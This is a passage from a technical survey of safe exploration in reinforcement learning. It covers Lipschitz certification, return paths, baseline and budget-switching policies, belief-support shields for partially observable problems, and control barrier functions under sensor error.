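On a line, measurements on the near side of the unsafe band can't certify the far side under the Lipschitz rule, however many the agent takes and even if it could jump across. Each measurement certifies every state within a certain distance, so one that reached the far side would also certify the unsafe states in between. The rule can't certify unsafe states if L is correct and the lower bound holds.

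The return test also excludes safe places that the agent can't leave. The floor of a crater may be safe to drive on, but a rover that can't climb out has to stay away. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, call such places "safe islands". An agent that enters one may survive, but it could be stuck with poor rewards forever.

*Safe exploration in Markov decision processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) made the ability to return central to safety. According to Turchetta and colleagues, the agent in that paper considers only policies that let it recover from any state it visits. SHERPA's backups serve the same purpose over a short horizon. Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows random transitions, but it must solve a large linear program at every step, and each square in their Mars experiment was 20 metres wide. Its guarantee applies to each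 time step separately, so the risk can compound over a long run.

Roderick and colleagues point out that the agent must also know in advance how a state's observable features determine what its actions do there. If it misreads those features, it may count on a return path that doesn't exist. The Mars experiment by Turchetta and colleagues shows a similar failure. One version of the rover checked that it could return, but its movement model treated the ground as flat. Every square therefore seemed to have a way back, and the rover drove into the crater.

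### Learning what an action does from similar actions

An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead can apply the Lipschitz assumption to the transitions instead of a safety measure. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the same action has similar results in similar states, and that similar actions have similar results in the same state. If the agent has seen action a′ lead from s′ to s″, then action a in state s must lead to somewhere within

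L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

of s″. Each past transition gives such a range, and the true result lies in all of them. A state is safe if the agent has an action there whose possible results are all in the safe set.

In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, and further out the mud gets deeper until, at 9 on either side, the robot can't move. The constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1, and the robot knows at the start that the firm ground is safe. Suppose it has jumped from 3 to 0 with the command −3. From position 4, the same command must land it within 3 of position 0, which is on the firm ground. So before it has ever been to 4, the robot knows that it can get back from there. The mud would actually shorten the jump, and the robot would land at 1.5. The robot may jump to 4 only if every place where that jump could land is also safe.

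This guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, and the agent doesn't have to measure danger, but it must know its own position exactly. One wrong position in its record could make it rule out the true result of a later action, so the robot might jump into mud it can't leave. The designer must also know the two constants. Bıyık and colleagues note that if the agent learned them during exploration, the guarantee would no longer be certain.

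In the mud, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while the safe explorers kept going. The algorithm worked best when it chose the actions that would remove the most uncertainty, rather than those expected to enlarge the safe set the most. In a second simulation, with hills and much shorter jumps, random exploration didn't fail, and no method found the whole safe set within 600 actions. Both simulations have only one state variable, and the boundary the agent has to explore grows exponentially with the number of variables.

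When transitions are random, the agent has to identify every possible outcome of an action before taking it. Roderick and colleagues handle this with analogies. Their example is the tightrope walker Philippe Petit, who would practise on a rope a few feet off the ground before walking between two buildings, each a thousand feet tall. The designer gives the agent a function that matches each outcome on the practice rope to one on the real rope, and a bound Δ on the total difference between the probabilities of matching outcomes.

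The agent must also know a number τ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ. It can use an analogy to rule out an outcome if Δ is at most τ/4. Suppose τ is 0.2, so Δ can be at most 0.05. A slip that is possible on the real rope then has a probability of at least 0.15 on the practice rope, while a slip that is impossible on the real rope has a probability of at most 0.05 on the practice rope. With enough practice, the walker can tell the two cases apart. Without a known τ, no amount of practice would rule out a very rare slip.

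With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is also limited. This second guarantee requires that the agent can always learn how to return from the next action it needs by using something similar enough in its current safe set. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are strong, but argue that they are necessary to guarantee both safety and near-optimal reward.

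An agent can use analogies to cross a gap between safe areas. One of the test environments had five islands of grid cells surrounded by dangerous cells, and the agent could jump from one island to another. By practising jumps within an island, it can learn where a similar jump over the danger would land. It still has to establish a way back before it jumps.

The agents that explored safely entered no dangerous states in this environment or in a platform game. Agents using three ordinary algorithms entered an average of 915, 85 and 5,016 dangerous states in the first environment, and 768, 83 and 542 in the platform game.

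The agent knows from the start which actions are immediately dangerous and only has to learn which ones lead to danger later. In the platform game, it treats two positions as analogous only if they have the same type of surface. If it mistook ice for concrete, it would apply what it had learned on concrete to a jump from ice, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Falling back on a baseline policy

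A designer who can't quantify L may still have a controller that performs the task safely but not very well. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) uses such a controller as a baseline.

Their agent first stores state-action pairs from the baseline's runs. It treats a state as known if it lies within a distance θ of a stored state. In a known state, the agent takes the action stored for the nearest state and adds a little random noise with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, it follows the baseline until it returns to a known one. After a run that earned nearly as much as the best so far, it stores the new states and keeps the altered actions that seemed to improve the return.

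The agent infers risk from how unfamiliar its state is, without measuring danger directly. This inference can be wrong, because an unfamiliar state may be harmless and a familiar one may be right next to an obstacle. If the threshold θ is too large, the agent treats unfamiliar states as known and doesn't call on the baseline when it needs to. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance the baseline covers in one step, which is a rule of thumb rather than a safety bound.

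In a simulated parking task, the baseline took the longer route around an obstacle. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1. With σ = 0.0009, the agent never crashed but did only slightly better than the baseline. With σ = 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle. Over 500 trials, it averaged a total reward of 3,053 and 78.8 crashes, or about one crash every six trials. That reward was 29% higher than the roughly 2,375 the baseline would have earned at 4.75 per trial. Raising σ to 0.9 caused many more crashes and reduced the reward.

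Learning can also move an agent away from danger. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the reward favoured an upright pole near the middle of the track, and the known states gradually contracted towards that position. At the riskiest useful setting, the agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the last 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half.

The baseline is safe only under the conditions in which it was tested. When García and Fernández increased the standard deviation of the random steering disturbance from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent collided repeatedly, even with σ = 0. They give no formal guarantee for the exploration phase, and they accept some accidents as necessary for improving on the baseline.

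### Switching when the budget runs low

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) judge safety by predicted harm instead of familiarity. Each step has a cost, and the expected discounted cost of an episode must stay within a budget d. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a trusted policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data.

Before each action, the program adds the discounted cost so far, C, to a forecast Q of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action once and then follows the trusted policy. It permits the action if

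C + γ^t · Q < d,

where t is the number of steps taken. Otherwise, the trusted policy chooses the action. The forecast comes from a learned model and includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, so it is deliberately too high.

For example, suppose the budget is 5. If the agent has used 2, the forecast is 3 and γ^t is 0.8, the total is 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4, so the agent may proceed. Suppose that later the agent has used 3, the forecast for the next action is 4 and γ^t is 0.7. The total is now 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, which exceeds the budget, so the trusted policy takes over.

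The agent trains its own policy in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends when the trusted policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the trusted policy's future reward. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch whenever it can safely get more reward on its own. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages it to collect data that improve the model. As the model improves, the forecasts become less pessimistic and the trusted policy takes over less often.

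Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs assume Gaussian noise, known limits on how irregular the dynamics are, and a model with correct uncertainty estimates. They also assume that, from every state, the trusted policy has an expected cost no higher than the best permitted policy's, even in states the trusted policy would never enter itself. This is a strong requirement for a policy trained in a simulator.

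Like any limit on expected cost, the guarantee doesn't rule out entering fatal states. If entering one costs 1 and everything else costs nothing, a budget of 0.01 still allows an average of ten or more fatal entries in 1,000 episodes. With a budget of zero, the rule never permits the agent's own action, because neither C nor Q can be negative. An agent with only one life would need limits on the probability of entering particular states and a way to learn in a single run without resets, both of which Wendl and colleagues list as future work.

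In five simulated tasks, the trusted policies were trained under altered dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five, and it did at least as well as every other method that also did so. Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled racing car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. Across five repetitions, the car stayed within the budget during training and by the end earned about twice as much reward as the trusted policy. These programs measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks. The results suggest that this works in practice, but the proof assumes that the uncertainty is right.

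The agent has to measure both its state and the cost of each step. If its sensor recorded only half of each cost, the true cost could reach twice the budget before the rule intervened. If the sensor missed one kind of harm completely, the learned model would not predict it, and the agent would have no reason to switch.

### From one safe control to similar ones

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) compares whole control plans instead of states. A plan might have a vehicle accelerate in one direction, then in another, before turning back. The designer provides at least one plan known to be safe and assumes that the distribution of the system's state changes smoothly with the plan and with time.

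The agent knows which states are unsafe, but not how likely each plan is to lead to them, because random disturbances such as wind affect the motion. In each round, it runs one plan many times and estimates how often the system is in the safe region and how often it ends where someone can reset it. It extends these estimates to similar plans, with a margin for uncertainty. It then chooses the plan it is least sure about among those whose lower bounds are at least 1 − ε for safety and 1 − ξ for ending where a reset is possible.

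Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that every chosen plan meets both thresholds if each plan is run often enough. Let η be the uncertainty at which exploration stops. For a sufficiently smooth system, the number of plans grows at most as 1/η³, and the number of runs the proof requires for each plan can grow as 1/η⁹. Halving η could therefore require eight times as many plans and 512 times as many runs of each.

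The safety threshold also applies to each moment separately. If ten runs are each outside the safe region for a different tenth of the time, nine are inside at every moment, so the plan passes with ε = 0.1 even though every run has left the region. If leaving were permanent, as a fatal crash is, failed runs would stay outside and the threshold would limit the chance of ever failing. Even then, 20 of 200 runs could fail. The method reduces the number of failures but doesn't rule them out, so it suits systems that someone can repair or replace.

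In simulations of a vehicle moving in a square with a turbulent area, an agent with strict thresholds (ε = ξ = 0.1) tried a much narrower range of plans in 1,000 rounds than it did without thresholds. Plans close to a threshold acted as bottlenecks, because the agent needed very precise estimates before it could go past them. As with the two plains, the agent may never reach a group of safe plans if every gradual path there from its starting plan passes through unsafe ones.

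The stricter agent also predicted safety badly for plans chosen at random, with a mean squared error of 0.70 compared with 0.002 for the agent without thresholds. The paper's formula lowers the estimated probability of safety towards zero for plans far from any the agent has tried, so many of these errors are probably underestimates of safety. Errors in measuring the vehicle's position are more dangerous. If the agent records runs of a plan as having stayed inside the safe region when they left it, it overestimates the safety of that plan and of every similar plan.

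## When different states look the same

The agents in the previous section had to know exactly where they were, but an agent's sensors often don't show this. Two corridors may look identical to a robot, although only one ends at a staircase. An action that is safe in one state can then be fatal in another that looks the same to the agent.

Researchers model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transition law and reward of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set Z of observations. When action a brings the system to state s′, the agent receives observation z with probability O(z | a, s′) but doesn't see s′ itself.

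The agent can keep a belief b, which gives each state a probability. If it knows the model's probabilities, it updates its belief after every step by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(z | a, s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / c,

where the sum runs over all states s, P is the transition law, and c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief support B is the set of states with positive probability. The agent can update it without knowing any probabilities, because the new support contains every state that action a can reach from B and in which observation z is possible.

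Whether a policy is certain to be safe from a belief b depends only on the support of b, which is the set of states that b gives nonzero probability. The policy's risk from b is the average of its risks from the individual states, weighted by b. This average is zero only if the risk is zero from every state in the support, however unlikely that state is. So if two beliefs have the same support, either both have a perfectly safe policy or neither does.

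### Two safe states with no safe action in common

Suppose an agent is at a fork and has to go left or right. In state L, going left is fatal and going right leads to a safe place, G. In state R, going right is fatal and going left leads to G. The two states give the same observation.

Each state has a safe action, but no action is safe for an agent with the support {L, R}. Going left kills it if it is in L, and going right kills it if it is in R. Even if the agent is 99% sure that it is in L, its safest action, going right, still has a 1% chance of killing it.

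Now give the agent a third action, "look", which leaves the state unchanged and shows whether it is L or R. Afterwards the support is either {L} or {R}, and the agent knows which way to go. Looking earns no reward, but it is the only safe action when the support is {L, R}, because it is the only one that is harmless in both states.

The agent could also survive by looking forever, even if it learned nothing from looking, like the agent in the first section that stayed at its fork. But if the agent can't wait, it needs the information to survive. For example, if it is on a raft that will reach the fork after one more look, an uninformative look only postpones the fatal choice.

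The look doesn't have to work every time. If it reveals the state half the time and otherwise shows nothing, the support either shrinks to one state or stays at {L, R}, in which case the agent can look again. If the look is wrong one time in ten, each reading is possible in both states, so the support never shrinks. Starting from even odds, three readings that agree reduce the chance of a mistake to 1 in 730, and more would reduce it further but never to zero.

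### Finding the winning region

A winning region is a set of belief supports from each of which some policy is certain to avoid every fatal state. A program can find the largest such region by deletion:

1. List all belief supports that contain no fatal state.
2. For each support on the list, check whether the agent has an action after which every possible next support is also on the list. If it has none, delete the support.
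3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass deletes nothing.

To run this on the fork, add a state A just before it. The only action in A is "go on", which leads to either L or R without showing which. The agent recognises A, G and the fatal state F, and it can stay in G. Without the look, the program gives these results:

| Support | Possible next supports | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
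| {A} | Go on: {L, R} | Kept | Deleted |
| {L} | Left: {F}. Right: {G} | Kept | Kept |
| {R} | Left: {G}. Right: {F} | Kept | Kept |
| {L, R} | Left: {F} or {G}. Right: {F} or {G} | Deleted | |
| {G} | Stay: {G} | Kept | Kept |

A third pass deletes nothing, so the winning region consists of {L}, {R} and {G}. An agent in A is already in danger, even though it knows which state it is in, no fatal state is one step away, and each of the two states ahead has a safe action. A would be safe if the agent could see which state it had reached after moving.

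When looking is an option, {L, R} passes the test because looking leads to {L} or {R}, and both are on the list. The program then deletes nothing, and A is safe as well.

Every support that remains after the last pass has an action that keeps the agent among the remaining supports, so the agent can stay there forever. The passes work backwards from the fatal states, like the earlier calculation of backward reachable sets, so no policy that starts from a deleted support can guarantee safety.

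Supports aren't enough for weaker guarantees. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows this with an agent that only needs some chance of surviving forever. Its first step takes it to state 1 or state 2, which look the same. The agent can reach a fatal state from state 1, but it never leaves state 2, so it has some chance of surviving. In the graph of supports, however, {1, 2} can lead to the fatal state at every step, which makes failure look inevitable. The graph leaves out that the longer the agent survives, the more likely it is to be in state 2.

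### How ambiguity makes the computation expensive

A set of n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, and each could be a belief support. Twenty states have about a million such subsets, and 60 have more than 10^18. States that give different observations can't be in the same support, so the amount of computation depends less on the total number of states than on how many of them look alike.

The test problems in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) show the difference. In Obstacle, a robot must find the exit of a grid with traps. It is unsure where it started and how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. The eight-by-eight version has 65 states but 2.9 × 10^17 belief supports. In Evade, a robot with a limited range of vision must escape a faster one. One version has 4,232 states but only 1.1 × 10^8 supports,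 because far fewer of its states look alike.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, deciding whether a perfectly safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's running time grows exponentially on the hardest problems. They also prove that a safe policy may need exponentially large memory, because the agent may have to remember which of a huge number of supports it is in.

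Many practical problems are easier than the worst case. Junges and colleagues build the winning region from the inside instead of deleting supports from a complete list. They also want the agent to reach a goal with probability 1, so that it doesn't simply wait somewhere safe. Their program works as follows:

1. It uses a logic solver to look for a simple policy that succeeds from some support. The simplest policies respond to each observation in the same way every time, without any memory.
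2. It adds that support to the region.
3. It treats "follow this policy from here" as a new action, which later policies can use as a shortcut.

The program combines simple policies in this way to produce behaviour that needs memory. It only has to store the largest winning supports, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. The union of two winning supports may not be winning, since {L} and {R} can both be winning when {L, R} isn't.

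The program can stop at any time because the region it has built never contains an unsafe support, though it may omit some safe ones. In the larger Obstacle problem, it found a policy for the starting position in less than a second, with a region of 4.5 × 10^9 supports. After 30 seconds, the region was about 84,000 times as large, which gives an explorer more freedom. The program finished all 12 test problems, each within 15 minutes. A standard verification tool that worked on the complete graph of supports finished only three.

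### Why a small permitted risk can be harder to check

Guaranteed safety is a strict requirement, so a designer may instead allow a small risk δ of ever entering a fatal state. If the agent can observe its state and the probabilities are known, a computer can find the lowest achievable risk in polynomial time. In a POMDP, the problem of deciding whether some policy keeps the risk below δ is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it correctly for every model. Chatterjee and colleagues report that even approximating the best achievable probability is undecidable.

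The result holds even if the designer knows the whole model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon for the closely related problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward over an infinite horizon. Checking for certain safety involves only finitely many supports, but a policy that is allowed some risk may have to distinguish between beliefs, of which there are infinitely many.

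A finite horizon removes this obstacle. With four actions and four observations, there are 16^10, or about 10^12, possible histories of ten steps. A policy without random choices assigns one action to each history, so there are finitely many such policies, and a computer could in principle calculate the risk of each. A policy that chooses randomly can't do better than the best of these, because its risk is an average of theirs.

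A program can't settle the infinite case by trying longer and longer horizons. The best probability of surviving H steps never rises as H increases, so once it drops below 1 − δ, no policy meets the limit. Until then, the program can't determine in general whether the probability will drop below 1 − δ at a longer horizon.

Some methods also guarantee safety with certainty over a finite horizon. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes one for an agent surrounded by other moving agents. The program works backwards from the last step and keeps a support only if it contains no dangerous states and has an action that leads only to supports kept for the next step. Such a check doesn't protect the agent after the horizon unless the agent ends in a region that is permanently safe.

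The infinite problem also becomes solvable if the agent sometimes learns its exact state. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, study models in which each visit to a state has a positive probability of revealing it. An example could be a positioning signal that often drops out but is never wrong. The table compares these models with general POMDPs for an agent that must reach a goal. It also covers avoiding fatal states on the way, if the model treats them as states the agent can't leave.

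| Question | POMDPs in general | Revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Can it get as close to probability 1 as it likes? | Undecidable | Exponential time |
| What is its best probability of success, to a given accuracy? | Undecidable | Exponential time |

The fork shows how the first two questions differ. If a look is wrong one time in ten, the agent can bring its chance of reaching G as close to 1 as it likes, but never to exactly 1. Asadi and colleagues prove that this combination can't happen in a revealing POMDP.

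Revealing the state makes it possible to compute the risk, but the risk may not be small. If the two states are equally likely and the agent can't look, but learns its state half the time when it arrives at the fork, its best chance of survival is 75%.

### Shields built from winning regions

A program can turn a winning region into a shield by allowing an action only if every possible next support is in the region. At the fork, the shield allows only "look" when the support is {L, R}, and "look" or "right" when it is {L}. As with the earlier shields, the learner can choose any allowed action.

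A shield that only avoids fatal states may let the agent wait forever. A shield that also requires a goal to stay reachable keeps the agent out of dead ends. The agent then reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action, but there is no limit on how long this takes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of region to restrict a program that plans while it acts.

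Carr and colleagues combined such shields with five deep reinforcement learning methods in six grid worlds, including Obstacle and Evade. Computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. With REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never broke it. The shielded agent's result follows from the proof, since the shield had a correct list of possible transitions, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works.

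Giving the learner the belief support without a shield didn't make it safe. A learner that maximises expected reward may choose an action that would be fatal in one possible state if it earns a high reward in the others. In one Obstacle run, an unshielded agent valued going south at 784 and going west at 733. Going south was good from some of its possible positions but risked a collision from others. The agent went south and hit an obstacle two steps later.

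In Evade, the robot can scan the whole grid instead of moving, much like the look at the fork. At one point in a run, the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the robot scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot might be.

Shields also helped the agents learn in most of the grid worlds. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one took about 47 steps and reached the exit, so it received the exit reward much more often. In Evade, however, a shielded agent that moved at random reached the goal only 8% of the time, compared with about 1% without a shield.

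A shield can also reduce the reward. In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and its movements are uncertain. An unshielded rover could often finish in under 13 steps by risking running out of energy. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise get stranded, so the rover sometimes needed several attempts to cross. In very short episodes, the unshielded rover earned more.

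Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent could do without its shield after 1,000 episodes. When they removed it suddenly, the agent broke the rule 1,867 times during training and 502 times afterwards. When they phased it out, the numbers fell to 27 and 5. The remaining violations may be acceptable if they are minor collisions, but not if they are fatal.

### Knowing what is possible without knowing how likely it is

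The deletion algorithm checks only whether an action can lead to a state, so it treats a transition with a probability of one in a million the same as one with a probability of one half. The same shield therefore works for every POMDP with the same possible transitions and observations, and the agent can learn the probabilities and rewards while it explores.

For a shield that only avoids fatal states, the list of transitions may also include some that can't happen, as long as it includes all that can. Such a list is a bounding model. Extra transitions enlarge the supports and may rule out safe actions, but they never make a fatal action look safe, as a missing transition can. Suppose the agent may slip while looking and slide over the edge, but the list omits this. The program would then keep {L, R} in the winning region, and the shield would allow the agent to look.

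If the shield must also guarantee that the agent can reach a goal, extra transitions are harmful too, because the guarantee might depend on a route that doesn't exist. Carr and colleagues therefore require an exact list of transitions in this case.

The agent also needs an accurate model of which observations are possible in each state. If it receives an observation that its model rules out for the true state, it removes that state from its support, and the shield then blocks actions based only on states the agent isn't in.

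### Splitting a large problem into parts

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the cost by dividing the states into parts. In Obstacle, for example, each quarter of the grid becomes one part. The method has four steps:

1. Each part gets its own model, which also includes the states just outside that the agent could enter in one step. The model treats these as places where the agent stays, because another part is responsible for what happens there.
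2. The program computes a shield for each part. To allow for an agent arriving from elsewhere, it includes the states from which the agent could have entered.
3. While the agent acts, the program tracks which states in each part it may be in.
4. The agent may take only the actions that the shields of all the relevant parts allow.

The program stopped any computation that took longer than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. These are some of the results:

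| Problem | States | Time for one shield | Time for shields by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Not finished | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 grid | 4,609 | Not finished | 860 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 grid | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | Not finished | 4,601 s |

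In Intercept, the agent has to catch another robot before it leaves the grid. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. Their results show about a fivefold increase in the number of states, apart from one Evade problem that was too large for them to count. The increase in belief supports could be far greater, but they don't report it.

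Agents with the divided shields had no safety violations in the experiments. The figures for unshielded agents, 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, are identical to those from 2022, although the new experiments cover four grid worlds instead of six. The figures may therefore have been reused from 2022.

The safety proof shows that no allowed action leads to a fatal state, but not that an allowed action always exists. At the fork, suppose that L belongs to one part and R to another, and the agent can't look. The shield for the first part allows only "right" and the shield for the second allows only "left", so no action satisfies both. If the agent can look, both shields allow looking, so it has an allowed action. A designer therefore has to check that the shields never leave the agent without an allowed action, or put states that look alike in the same part.

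### Shields for unknown probabilities

A designer who permits a small risk needs to know which transitions are possible and how probable each one is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a shield when these probabilities are unknown. Their program samples every action in every state many times, usually in a simulator, and computes an interval for each transition probability. It then assumes the worst combination of probabilities that the intervals allow.

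The shield starts with a risk budget, the highest permitted probability of ever breaking the safety rule. For every state, the program calculates an upper limit on the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible from there. The shield allows an action if its worst-case expected risk is within the current budget.

Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and an action leads either to a path with no further risk or to a ledge with a remaining risk of 20%. If the samples give an interval of 10% to 20% for the probability of reaching the ledge, the worst-case risk is 20% × 20% = 4%, and the shield allows the action. With fewer samples, the interval might be 0% to 40%. The worst-case risk would then be 8%, and the shield would block the action.

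Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the original budget. The uncertainty about whether the intervals contain the true probabilities applies only once, so it doesn't compound as the agent keeps exploring.

As in the tightrope example, samples alone can't rule out a very rare transition. The designer therefore has to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

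The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. With few samples, they were so cautious that the agents earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the program at first couldn't build a shield. Agents using shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level when samples were limited. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure, so the proof is better evidence of safety than these measurements.

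The method assumes that the agent observes its state. The shield can use a description of the state that leaves out details irrelevant to safety, but it has to observe that description exactly, because it assigns a separate risk budget to each possible next state. If the agent couldn't tell the path from the ledge, it wouldn't know which budget applied.

The method also can't be fully extended to POMDPs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their best shield excludes no policy that is safe under all the probabilities the intervals allow. No program can both build such a shield for every POMDP and check whether it allows any policy, because that would decide whether a policy within the risk limit exists, which is undecidable. A shield for a partially observed problem with a permitted risk must therefore sometimes rule out safe policies, use a finite horizon, or rely on further assumptions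 about what the agent can observe.

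## When the sensor makes mistakes

The shields in the previous section relied on a correct list of what the agent can observe in each state, but real sensors make mistakes. A camera may place a wall half a metre too far away, or fail to detect a person at all. If the error always stays within a known limit, the agent can allow for it and still be guaranteed safe. A missed detection has no such limit, so the designer can only make misses rare and show by testing that they are rare.

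### Errors with a known limit

Suppose the true state always lies within ε of the agent's estimate. An action is then safe only if it would be safe from every state within that distance. The quadrotor flying at 1 m/s, 2.5 metres from a wall, had a braking margin of 0.42 metres. If its distance reading can be off by 0.3 metres and its speed reading by 0.1 m/s, it might really be 2.2 metres away and moving at 1.1 m/s. Its margin would then be −0.32 metres, so the agent can no longer count this reading as safe.

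The usable safe set can also vanish. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives an equation that could describe a robot on a rounded ridge. The robot's position x is its distance in metres to the right of the crest, with drops at x = 1 and x = −1. The robot slides away from the crest at a speed equal to its distance from it, and its motor adds a velocity u. To avoid falling, it needs u ≤ −1 at the right edge and u ≥ 1 at the left. If the estimate of x is 0 and can be off by a metre, the robot could be at either edge, and no command is safe at both, which makes this a continuous version of the fork in the previous section.

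A control barrier function, which limits how fast the agent may approach the boundary of its safe set, runs into this problem sooner. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the inequality permits u = 0 only where x² is at most 1/3. If the estimate is 0 and the error can exceed 0.58 metres, u = 0 fails at both ends of the error region. A push in either direction makes the violation worse at one end, so no command satisfies the inequality across the whole region. Near an edge, the same error does less harm because the direction to push is clear.

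Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build the error into the inequality. Let p be the rate at which h would change without any control, and q the effect of one unit of control on that rate. At the estimated state x̂, the control u must satisfy

p(x̂) + q(x̂) · u − ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)),

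where L_p, L_α and L_q are Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly p, α(h) and q change from one state to the next. The subtracted term is the most by which the rest of the inequality could be wrong. It grows with the size of u, because the agent is also unsure what its control will do. If a control satisfies this inequality at every moment, the true state stays in the safe set.

The inequality is quick to check but stricter than necessary. On the ridge, it guarantees a permitted command everywhere only if the error stays below about 0.15 metres, while checking every possible position separately would allow 0.58 metres.

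Dean and colleagues also rearrange the inequality to calculate the largest error that a designer can tolerate in each state. If a program learns to estimate the state from camera images, the designer can use this limit to decide where to collect training data. They assume that the error in a state is at most Lγ + σ/√N, where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, and L and σ depend on the learning method. With Lγ = 0.05 and σ = 1, for example, a tolerable error of 0.15 requires more than 100 nearby examples, and a tolerable error of 0.10 requires more than 400. The condition applies to the whole safe set, so someone has to collect images everywhere the agent might explore before it goes there.

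The method was tested in simulation on a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. When its pitch reading was off by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier function let it leave the safe set, while the robust one kept it inside. The result was the same when a program trained on 800 images estimated the pitch and position. However, the largest error in the run with the robust barrier was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the proof didn't strictly cover that run. The method also assumes that no two states produce the same image. Designers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the inequality, with a penalty, when no control satisfies it. This ensures that the controller can always choose a control, but that control may be unsafe.

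### Keeping a permitted action available

A controller can obey the inequality at every moment and still reach a place where nothing satisfies it. Nanayakkara and colleagues show this with equations that describe a mass on a spring with friction. The mass must stay out of an ellipse around the point where it is at rest in the middle, and friction keeps drawing it towards that point. With position x₁ and velocity x₂, the effect of the control on h is

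q = 2x₂ − x₁/2.

Pushing forwards makes the mass safer where q is positive, and pushing backwards makes it safer where q is negative. If both readings can be off by 0.5, the agent's value for q can be off by 1.25, so it may be unable to determine which way to push. In simulation, the controller always chose a command that was safe for every possible state when one existed, but from several starting points it still steered the mass into a region where no such command existed. Dean and colleagues' method can't be used with errors this large.

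A second barrier, h₂ = q − 0.1, fixes this by keeping the mass where pushing forwards helps. The control always affects h₂ in the same direction, so a strong enough forward push satisfies it too. Each barrier sets a minimum push, and the controller uses the larger of the two. If the mass starts where q is negative, a mirrored version keeps it on that side by pushing backwards. With both versions available, the simulated mass avoided the ellipse and the region without safe commands, despite random errors of up to 0.5.

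Some systems need a third barrier to protect the second, and so on. This repair works when all the barriers require pushing in the same direction, but it can fail when they don't, as on the ridge. A second barrier could keep the robot to the left of the crest, where pushing right protects it from the left edge. But the controller would have to push left to stop the robot from crossing the crest. These requirements conflict if the robot can't tell the edge from the crest.

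With an error of one metre, no controller could keep the robot on the ridge. The estimate could stay at 0 wherever the robot was on the ridge, so the controller would issue the same commands from every starting point. If two robots started at different points and received the same commands, the distance between them would grow exponentially, and at least one would go over an edge.

The proofs also assume a single control of unlimited strength. The paper's simplest formula can give a push of 25 units in a state where 1.25 would be enough, and a real motor may not be able to push that hard.

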